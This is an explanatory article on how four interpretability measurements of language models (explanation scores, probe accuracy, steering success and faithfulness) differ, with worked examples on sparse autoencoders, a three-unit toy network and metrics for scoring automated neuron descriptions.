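# Explanation Scores, Probe Accuracy, Steering Success and Faithfulness: Four Interpretability Measurements and How They Differ

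## Units, activations and the four questions researchers ask of them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need this study because training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and developers design the training procedure but not the method the trained model uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover that method. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) consider a network's decision-making understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach another practical goal, such as better control.

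Researchers commonly use four measurements to support claims that they understand a model. An explanation score measures how well a written description predicts when a part of the model becomes active. Probe accuracy measures how well a simple classifier reads a concept out of the model's internal state. Steering success measures how far an edit to that state shifts the output. Faithfulness measures how closely an account of the model agrees with what the model computes. The same part of a model can score high on one of these measurements and low on another.

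### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a transformer, the design most current language models use, each layer reads the list and adds its output to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total as a shared communication channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token that could come next.

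Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents the sentiment of film reviews, meaning whether they are favourable or unfavourable. The simplest candidate is a neuron, a single number that a layer computes. If one neuron is large on "a delight from start to finish" and near zero on "two hours I will never get back", it looks like a sentiment neuron. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, so the same neuron might also be large on recipes or French place names.

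That is one reason to look at directions instead. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a single value. For an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the value is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

A unit is anything that yields one number per input, such as a neuron or a direction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broadest possible definition, under which any scalar function of the network's input can be a unit.

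### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding directions without a list of concepts to look for. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train on activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from *z*:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b*. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and an SAE usually has several times as many latents as the activation has numbers. For example, if the activation has 2,048 numbers and the expansion factor is eight, the SAE has 16,384 latents.

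The standard training objective minimizes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second penalizes the total size of the latents, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, and pushes most of them to exactly zero on any given token. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for *k*. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as only a few are present at once. If that is right, a long list of latents, most of them zero, is a natural way to separate the concepts.

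The training objective has no term for sentiment or any other concept, so a latent has no name until somebody describes it. Each latent has a row of *E*, which determines how strongly it activates, and a column of *D*, which is what it contributes to the rebuilt activation. The equations do not require these two vectors to point the same way.

### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a label. To probe for sentiment, they would collect reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, record the model's activations at one layer, fit weights that separate the two classes, and measure accuracy on held-out reviews. If accuracy is high, sentiment can be decoded from that layer, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing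 that no later step uses.

Steering changes the activations while the model generates text. The researcher picks a vector *v* and a strength α, and replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*. Common choices for *v* are the weights of the sentiment probe, the decoder column of an SAE latent, and the average activation on favourable reviews minus the average on unfavourable ones. If the model writes more favourable reviews than it does without steering, the steering has worked, at least on those prompts.

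Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many texts. If a researcher ablates the sentiment unit and the model can no longer finish "Overall, I thought the film was" in keeping with the review, the researcher has evidence that the output depends on the unit.

Patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another chosen input. One could run the model on a favourable review, run it again on a copy with "delight" changed to "bore", and move a single activation from the second run into the first. The difference between the two inputs determines what patching can detect. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". Patching between them helps to find what makes the answer Rome or Paris, but not what makes it a city, because both answers are cities.

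Researchers use ablation and patching to find and test circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that is thought to carry out a given task.

### The four questions

With these tools in hand, the four measurements can be set side by side.

| Question | What it relates | Usual number | Data it needs | Intervenes on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the description predict the activation? | Input to unit | Explanation score | A description, texts with the unit's recorded activations, and a judge who predicts activations from the description | No |
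| Can a label be read from the activation? | Unit to label | Probe accuracy | Activations on labelled inputs, some held out for testing | No |
| Does changing the activation change the output? | Intervention to output | Steering success | Prompts, a vector and a strength, and a way to score the output | Yes |
| Does the account match how the model gets its answer? | Account to computation | Faithfulness | An account specific enough to make predictions, and inputs or interventions that test them | Usually |

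*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the boundary marked in the last column using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A go together with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is counterfactuals (in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. A sentiment probe gives evidence of association, and so does a description that predicts when a latent activates, however high the score. In both cases, an earlier layer could be producing the activation and the model's verdict separately, without either influencing the other.

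Steering overcomes that objection but does not answer the fourth question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that information is present, showing that the system's behaviour depends on it, and establishing what role a component plays in the computation. The same intervention effect can be consistent with several accounts of that role. Suppose that adding a vector makes the model's reviews gloomier. The vector might represent the model's estimate of the reviewer's opinion, or it might raise the probability of a few dozen gloomy words regardless of what the reviewer thought. The count of gloomy reviews would be the same either way. To choose between these accounts, a researcher has to identify what else each one predicts (for instance, whether the vector also changes the model's answer to "Would the reviewer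 see it again?") and test it.

Joshi and colleagues find the same gap in work on circuits. Ablating a circuit shows that the ablation changes behaviour on the tested prompts, but researchers often go further and claim that the circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour.

### One latent, three jobs, one word

People confuse these very different questions largely because a single SAE latent can be used in all of the first three measurements. Suppose latent 4,071 is active on a number of enthusiastic reviews. A language model reads those texts and describes the latent as "positive sentiment". One researcher then uses the latent as a detector, flagging any text on which it exceeds a threshold. Another adds the latent's decoder column to the activations of the model being studied to make it write more kindly. The description, the detector and the steering vector are all called "the positive-sentiment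 feature", so a good result for one is easily mistaken for a good result for the others.

The answers can differ even before anyone intervenes on the model. Imagine 1,000 texts, of which 100 are positive, and suppose the latent is active on just ten, all of them rave reviews of films. As a detector of positive sentiment, the latent has no false positives but misses 90 of the 100 positive texts. As a prediction of the latent's activity, the description "positive sentiment" predicts activity on all 100 positive texts and is wrong on 90 of them. Oikarinen and colleagues note that published studies differ on which direction they score, so what one study calls precision another calls recall.

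The steering vector differs even more, because it uses the latent's column of *D*. The description and the detector both depend on when the latent activates, which its row of *E* determines. Oikarinen and colleagues accordingly distinguish input-based explanations, which describe what makes a unit activate, from output-based ones, which describe how its activation affects the output. They treat these as separate problems and suggest that an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly with two different descriptions.

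The word "feature" hides these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues list four things it refers to in mechanistic interpretability: individual neurons, linear directions, the dictionary elements of an SAE, and the nodes of a circuit. Some definitions are also stricter than others. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of the representation, so even a random direction qualifies, and showing that it means something takes further evidence. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it, so neither a probe result nor a steering result is enough on its own to show that something is a feature. Sharkey and colleagues say this confusion is why many researchers call one dimension of an SAE a "latent".

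Researchers also ask whether a feature represents a human concept or the model's own. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) finds a tension in the work of Anthropic, which acknowledges a sharp distinction between the features it extracts and human concepts, yet seems to rely on the two matching when it uses those features to explain a model.

"Faithful" is similarly ambiguous. Oikarinen and colleagues call a description of a unit faithful if it matches when the unit activates. In research on circuits, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit often counts as faithful if it is both necessary for a behaviour (removing it degrades the behaviour) and sufficient for it (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). A description of latent 4,071 could be perfectly faithful in the first sense even if no later layer used the latent. Readers therefore learn little from the word unless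 they also know what the account describes and how someone tested the agreement.

### Reliability, validity and random baselines

Any of the four numbers can mislead because it is unreliable or because it is invalid. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when arbitrary details of the procedure change. Barez and colleagues call this stability, and their examples of such details are the random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in training), small changes to settings, and paraphrases of the input. A measurement is valid if it tracks the property it is supposed to capture.

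A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the favourable reviews in a dataset are longer than the unfavourable ones. A sentiment probe trained on them might reach 95% accuracy with every seed by detecting length rather than sentiment. Testing the probe on reviews of equal length would expose the problem, but repeating the training with more seeds would not. A score that is 0.9 with one seed and 0.4 with the next is unreliable, so a single run is poor evidence.

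Joshi and colleagues observe that a probe with 95% accuracy does not single out "the sentiment direction", since many directions may do about as well. Accuracy could therefore be reliable, staying almost the same from run to run, while the direction the probe finds changes each time. That would be fine for someone who only wants a detector, but a serious problem for someone who wants to say where the model represents sentiment.

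*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. It rates probing as reproducible but not SAEs, and none of the four families meets all three standards.

A random baseline checks validity by repeating the measurement where the claimed property is absent by construction. For explanation scores, this can mean describing and scoring units in a network with random weights. For a probe, it can mean training on shuffled labels. Researchers can compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length, and a circuit with a random set of components of the same size. If the baseline scores nearly as high as the original measurement, the original score is not evidence for the property.

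The choice of baseline depends on the claim, because baselines remove different things. Shuffled labels break the link between activation and sentiment, so they show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Random weights remove whatever the model learned in training but leave much of the information about which words the text contained. A probe could beat chance on such a network just by detecting words like "delight". Sentiment would then meet the definition of decodable, but the result would not show what the trained model had learned.

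## A three-unit network in which the four measurements disagree

When two measurements disagree about a unit in a large language model, it is hard to tell which one is misleading, because nobody knows the model's full method. In a very small network, one can read the method from the weights. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network with three hidden units to show how a patching experiment can go wrong. All four measurements are easy to calculate by hand for this network.

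The network takes a number *x* and multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1), which gives the hidden activation *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*). It then multiplies the three hidden units by the weights (0, 2, 1) and adds the results:

*y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*

The network copies its input *x*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, to its output. Unit *h*₁ holds *x*, but its outgoing weight is zero. Unit *h*₂ has the largest outgoing weight, but its incoming weight is zero, so it always holds 0. Only *h*₃ both receives *x* and passes it to the output.

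A researcher who cannot see the weights might look for "the unit that represents *x*". The candidates are the three hidden units and the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, whose value on any input is (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 = *x*/√2.

### Measuring the four candidates

For the explanation score, take the description "the value of *x*" and compute the Pearson correlation between *x* and the candidate's activation. Oikarinen and colleagues write this as the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, divided by both standard deviations. Units *h*₁ and *h*₃ score a perfect 1, and so does *v*, because correlation ignores scale. Unit *h*₂ never varies, so its standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined. (The description "always 0" would predict *h*₂ perfectly, and its correlation would be undefined too.)

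A probe predicts from the candidate's value whether *x* is +1 or −1. With a threshold at zero, its accuracy is 100% on *h*₁, *h*₃ and *v*, and 50% on *h*₂, which is chance.

Steering adds an amount *a* to the candidate. This leaves *y* unchanged for *h*₁, and raises it by 2*a* for *h*₂ and by *a* for *h*₃. A step of length *a* along *v* adds *a*/√2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂. The change in *h*₁ has no effect on *y*, and the change in *h*₂ is doubled, so *y* rises by √2·*a*.

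Faithfulness is measured for a given account of the network, which here is "*x* reaches *y* through this candidate". One test is mean ablation, which replaces the candidate's value with its average (0 for every candidate) and checks whether *y* still follows *x*. Ablating *h*₁ changes nothing, because the output doesn't depend on it. Ablating *h*₂ also changes nothing, because *h*₂ is constant and already equals its average. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation deletes information that varies across inputs and keeps what is constant. If *h*₂ were stuck at 3, *y* would be *x* + 6, and zero ablation would lower the output by 6, while mean ablation would still change nothing. Ablating *h*₃ gives *h* = (*x*, 0, 0) and *y* = 0.

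Ablating *v* means subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

*h* − (*x*/√2)·*v* = (*x*, 0, *x*) − (*x*/2, *x*/2, 0) = (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*)

*y* = 2·(−*x*/2) + *x* = 0

The table lists these results. Its last column gives the output after patching the candidate with its value on another input *x*′, which the next part explains.

| Candidate | Value on *x* | Explanation score | Probe accuracy | *y* after adding *a* | *y* after mean ablation | *y* after patching from *x*′ |
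|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | *x* | 1 | 100% | *x* | *x* | *x* |
| *h*₂ | 0 | undefined | 50% | *x* + 2*a* | *x* | *x* |
| *h*₃ | *x* | 1 | 100% | *x* + *a* | 0 | *x*′ |
| *v* | *x*/√2 | 1 | 100% | *x* + √2·*a* | 0 | *x*′ |

Units *h*₁ and *h*₃ have the same activation on every input, so any score computed from activations alone is the same for both. A better description, more data or a stronger probe would not distinguish them. The two units differ only in their outgoing weights, and a researcher who cannot read those weights has to intervene on the units to find the difference.

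Unit *h*₂ has the opposite profile. It steers the output more strongly than any other candidate but carries no information about *x*. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar split in language models. *h*₂ is the best choice for someone who only wants to control *y*. But ranking the candidates by steering strength puts *h*₂ first, *v* second and *h*₃, the unit the network actually uses to compute *y*, third.

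None of the four measurements can substitute for another. Explanation score and probe accuracy agree throughout the table only because the network is so simple. If *h*₁ held *x* on half the inputs and 9*x* on the other half, the probe would still be right every time, but the correlation would fall to 0.78.

The row for *v* is more worrying because *v* passes every test that *h*₃ passes, including the causal ones. But *v* consists of one unit that has no effect on the output and another that is always zero.

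### How a dormant pathway works

Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged, as with *h*₁. They call a direction dormant, as with *h*₂, if swapping in its values from other real inputs makes almost no difference to the output, but some other value would. The direction *v* correlates with *x* because of *h*₁ and influences *y* through *h*₂.

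Patching joins the two. Suppose the network is running on *x* = 1 and the researcher patches *v* with its value on *x*′ = −1. That value is −0.71 instead of 0.71, a change of −1.41. Moving *h* by −1.41 along *v* subtracts 1 from both *h*₁ and *h*₂, so *h* goes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The output is 2·(−1) + 1 = −1, exactly what the network would produce on *x*′. In general:

*h* = ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*)

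*y* = (*x*′ − *x*) + *x* = *x*′

Unit *h*₃ still holds the old *x* throughout. The output changes because *h*₂, which is 0 on every real input, now has a value large enough to outweigh *h*₃. The ablation result has the same cause. Ablating *v* leaves *x* in *h*₃ but sets *h*₂ to −*x*/2, which cancels *h*₃'s contribution to the output.

A formula from Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, makes the mechanism more general. The effect of patching along a direction is the product of two numbers: how far the change of input moves the activation along that direction, and how strongly the output responds to movement along it. For most networks this is an approximation, but for a linear one like this it is exact. Per unit of change in *x*, the products are:

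- *h*₁: 1 × 0 = 0
- *h*₂: 0 × 2 = 0
- *h*₃: 1 × 1 = 1
- *v*: 1/√2 × √2 = 1

Mean ablation gives the same products, because here it is equivalent to patching from an input of 0. A successful patch or ablation therefore shows that a direction carries *x* and that moving along it changes *y*, but not that the network uses the direction to compute *y* from *x*.

The exact match between *v* and *h*₃ depends on the chosen weights. If the outgoing weight of *h*₂ were 1 instead of 2, patching *v* would move the output only halfway to *x*′. The match also depends on *v* mixing *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. A direction at angle α between *h*₁ and *h*₂ has an effect of sin 2α, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove that, in general, mixing disconnected and dormant directions equally gives the strongest effect.

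A systematic search can miss *h*₃. Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output. If the training rewards ever larger effects, it will not stop at *h*₃ in this network. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula, the largest possible effect is (1 + √10)/2, or about 2.08, along a direction close to (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching that direction from −1 into +1 takes *y* to about −3.2, although the network produces only +1 and −1 on its own inputs. This direction blends all three units, and its larger effect is no reason to prefer it to *h*₃ as an account of how the network works.

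### Exposing *v* with a joint patch

The direction *v* uses only *h*₁ and *h*₂. If the network really sent *x* through *v*, then replacing both of those units with their values on *x*′ should send *x*′ through as well. It does not:

*h* = (*x*′, 0, *x*)

*y* = 0·*x*′ + 2·0 + *x* = *x*

The pair as a whole transmits nothing, although the direction *v* inside it seems to transmit everything. This is because the other diagonal, *u* = (1, −1, 0)/√2, also carries *x*, but the output responds to it with the opposite sign, so patching *u* has an effect of −1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything they span (again approximately in general, and exactly here). For *v* and *u* the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. In normal operation their contributions to the output always cancel, but patching *v* alone changes one contribution without changing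 the other.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend this kind of comparison whenever someone reports the effect of a learned direction. The researcher patches the whole state at the same place and measures how much of the effect the network itself produces there. The result depends on which units the researcher counts as the whole state. Patching *h*₁ and *h*₂ together has no effect, which makes the whole effect of *v* suspect. Patching all three hidden units has an effect of 1, the same as *v*, so the comparison reveals no problem.

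Makelov and colleagues use a different check on real models. They remove the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and patch along what remains. If the effect disappears, it depended on that disconnected part. The check does not work on their toy network, because the output responds to only one direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. Removing the ignored part of either *v* or *h*₃ leaves this same direction, and patching along it gives *y* = *x*′ in both cases.

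Looking for activations that never occur naturally also helps. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use the term "hidden pathway" for a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. Their worked example is a small network with ReLU units that assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. They steer two class B activations with an untrained direction, the class A average minus the class B average. Both flip to class A, but in one case the only active unit is one that is inactive on every natural input of either class. That flip is little evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A.

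However, an unnatural activation can be harmless. Patching *h*₃ from *x*′ = −1 into *x* = 1 gives *h* = (1, 0, −1), which no input produces, since *h*₁ and *h*₃ normally agree. The patch does no harm because the output does not depend on *h*₁. Grant and colleagues consider such departures harmless to many claims when they cannot affect the computation being studied. For *v*, the unusual value is in *h*₂, and the whole effect depends on it.

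*Parasite Features* (2026) treats this case as one instance of a broader pattern, in which the direction that separates the inputs may encode something the model uses, but not for the task at hand. The two directions also need not be perpendicular.

### Is *h*₃ really the route?

Makelov and colleagues point out that nothing in their toy network justifies treating *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ as its real parts, as the argument so far has done. The hidden activation can also be written in terms of three other perpendicular directions: *v*, *p* = (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and *q* = (−1, 1, 1)/√3. In these coordinates, the hidden values are about (0.71*x*, −1.22*x*, 0) and the outgoing weights are about (1.41, 0, 1.73). The output is still *x*, but now *v* is the only coordinate that both receives *x* and passes it on, since *p* is disconnected and *q* is dormant.

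In this description, *h*₃ is the suspect because it is a mixture of *p* and *q*. The joint patch also points to the opposite conclusion, since replacing *p* and *q* together leaves *y* unchanged, just as replacing *h*₁ and *h*₂ did before. No experiment on the inputs and outputs of a purely linear network can settle which description is right.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept this conclusion. They rewrite the toy network's computation as *x* − *x* + *x* and treat it as a case where more than one account of the same network is correct. Makelov and colleagues answer that real transformers have meaningful parts that do different kinds of work, such as attention heads and MLP layers (blocks of neurons that process each token separately), so making a suspicious direction look like the true route there would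 require mixing numbers from different parts. The two groups also disagree about whether such directions occur in real language models and whether "illusion" is the right word for them. On either view, the claim that "the network sends *x* through *h*₃" depends on first dividing the network into *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and so does a test of its faithfulness.

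## Automated explanation scores: how well a description predicts activation

In the three-unit network, the description "the value of *x*" gave an exact prediction for every input, so the explanation score was a correlation between two columns of numbers. Descriptions of units in a language model are phrases such as "verbs that indicate a return", and somebody has to decide what such a phrase predicts for each text. An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers usually give this job to another language model.

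### From activating texts to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe and score the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize the procedure, which later work on SAEs has largely kept:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record the unit's activation on every token. Bills and colleagues used 50,000 texts and kept the 20 with the highest activations.
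2. Show those texts and activations to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some other texts to a judge, usually also a language model, which predicts the unit's activations without seeing them. The score measures how well the predictions match.

A low score can therefore mean that the unit follows no simple pattern, that the explainer missed the pattern, or that the judge misapplied a good description.

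Most of the GPT-2 descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored 0.8 or more. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for layer 10 neurons. Bills and colleagues raised that layer's average to 0.718 by looking for directions instead of neurons and adjusting each direction until its activations fitted the judge's predictions.

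Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They recorded activations over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer 40 short excerpts per latent, at a cost of about $200 per million descriptions. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, 15% did not activate on any of those 10 million tokens, so an average score for an SAE covers only the latents that the chosen texts activate.

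The choice of excerpts also affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that failed to cover weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activations produced descriptions that covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A researcher who uses only the strongest activations to both write and score descriptions will not notice that the descriptions fail to cover the weaker ones.

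### Simulation, detection, fuzzing, purity and the SAEBench score

Researchers have several ways to turn the judge's answers into a number.

| Score | What the judge does | How the answers become a number | Score for random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token | Pearson correlation with the true activations | 0 |
| Detection | Decides whether each text activates the unit | Share of correct answers, or AUC | 0.5 |
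| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text are ones that activate the unit | Share of correct answers, or AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept | Average precision, with texts ranked by the unit's activation | The share of texts that express the concept |
| SAEBench score | Decides which texts in a held-out set activate the latent | Share of correct answers | Depends on the mix of texts |

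AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half. If the judge answers only yes or no, AUC is the average of sensitivity (the share of activating texts it accepts) and specificity (the share of non-activating texts it rejects). For scores that are a share of correct answers, the 0.5 in the table assumes equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

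For purity, the judge gives each text a 0, 1 or 2. The researcher discards the ambiguous 1s and ranks the remaining texts by how strongly they activate the unit. Purity is high if the top-ranked texts express the concept.

SAEBench is a public set of tests for comparing SAEs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, call the SAEBench score "average precision", but the formula they give is for accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

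These scores penalize different mistakes. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. In a sample of ten tokens, "stop" might occur three times, twice after "don't" and once in "bus stop". If the latent has an activation of 8 on the first two occurrences and 0 on everything else, a judge using the broad description would predict 8 on all three, for a simulation score of 0.76. Without "bus stop" in the sample, the score would rise to 1, although the description would be just as broad. Paulo and colleagues note that researchers have traditionally run simulation only on texts that activate the unit, which leaves out such counterexamples.

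A description that names the right tokens but not the right context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Detection, however, does not require the judge to locate the activating token. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both methods, partly because they are cheap. They estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B as the judge costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

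The scores also correlated with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is useful evidence that the judges score descriptions sensibly. However, the raters' four options ranged from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation, and none covered a description that fits the text shown but also fits many texts on which the latent is inactive.

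### Activation vector, concept vector and metric

Oikarinen and colleagues fit nearly all of these procedures into one framework. For a set of test inputs, the activation vector *a* holds the unit's activation on each input. The concept vector *c* holds a number for each input that records whether the description applies, according to a human, a dataset label or a language model. A metric *s*(*a*, *c*) compares the two vectors and returns the score. Within this framework, studies such as a survey of human raters and a simulation by GPT-4 differ only in the source of *c*, the test inputs, the metric, and whether they work with whole inputs or tokens.

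Their example is a neuron in an image model that activates on pets. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so *a* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The description "dog" gives *c* = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "animal" gives *c* = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
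| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of activating pictures that the description covers. Precision is the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that are both covered and activating, divided by the number that are either or both. "Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, so only IoU ranks it above all three.

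A common way to check a description is to show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. A description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to some animals, would still get a perfect score.

Accuracy can make a poor description look almost as good as a correct one when the neuron is rarely active. On the six pictures, "pet" is right every time and "animal" only three times. If we add 994 landscapes with no animals in them, the neuron is inactive on all of them and none of the descriptions applies, so every description gains 994 correct predictions. "Animal" now has an accuracy of 0.997 and "cat" 0.998, while every number in the table stays the same.

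### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks that work for any metric. Both start with a unit and a concept vector that describes it well, then make the vector less accurate in a known way and test whether the score falls.

The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that activates on all cats. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until the number of positive labels has roughly doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad. A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

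The table shows the share of real units whose score fell, for ten of the 18 metrics.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
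| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

Only the first five metrics pass. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC averages precision over the levels of recall that a judge reaches at different decision thresholds.

Recall is computed only on active inputs, so extra positive labels can never lower it. Accuracy counts every input equally, and for a rare concept nearly all inputs are easy negatives. If a unit is active on a fraction γ of inputs, deleting half the positive labels of a perfect description lowers accuracy by only γ/2, or 0.0005 for a unit active on one input in a thousand.

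AUC has a similar weakness, because it measures false positives as a share of all inactive inputs. If a unit is active on 1% of inputs, and a description predicts activation on all of those plus an equal number of inactive ones, half of its positive predictions are wrong, but AUC falls only from 1 to about 0.995.

Bills and colleagues used top-and-random sampling to keep simulation practical. They scored each neuron on a mixture of its most strongly activating texts and some random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 of each. If a unit is active on 1% of inputs and an overly broad description wrongly labels another 1% as active, the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs carries a wrong label is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. In simulated trials, the score fell 22.6% of the time. In the rest, the sample contained no evidence that the description was too broad. Correlation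 is a good metric, and it fails here only because of the sample.

Real descriptions may not go wrong at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real categories. They replaced each concept with its parent or its largest subcategory in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The same five metrics passed, and recall still detected none of the descriptions that were too broad.

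They also took units whose function they already knew, mostly the output neurons of classifiers, and scored each one against every candidate description. A good metric should give the correct pairs the highest scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Hidden units may behave differently from output neurons, so this ranking is weaker evidence than the label tests.

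A good metric must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes, yet adding 1 to every activation of the units in one bird-recognition model lowered its result on the known-function test from about 0.9 to under 0.05, while the other metrics' results did not change. A constant shift has no functional importance because the next layer can absorb it, so Oikarinen and colleagues prefer correlation.

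### Rare latents and balanced test sets

Detection normally uses a test set with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. This makes the score easy to interpret, but the score doesn't reflect how rare activating texts are. If a judge using some description accepts 90% of activating texts and rejects 90% of non-activating ones, it is right 90% of the time on a balanced set. With the same description and 10,000 ordinary texts, 1% of which activate the latent, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 activating texts and 990 of the 9,900 others.

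| Measure | Balanced test set | Latent active on 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 texts that the judge accepted (about 8%) activate the latent. A judge that rejected every text would have an accuracy of 0.99. Many latents activate even more rarely. Paulo and colleagues say that, for each latent, less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts activate it. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand accepted texts would activate the latent.

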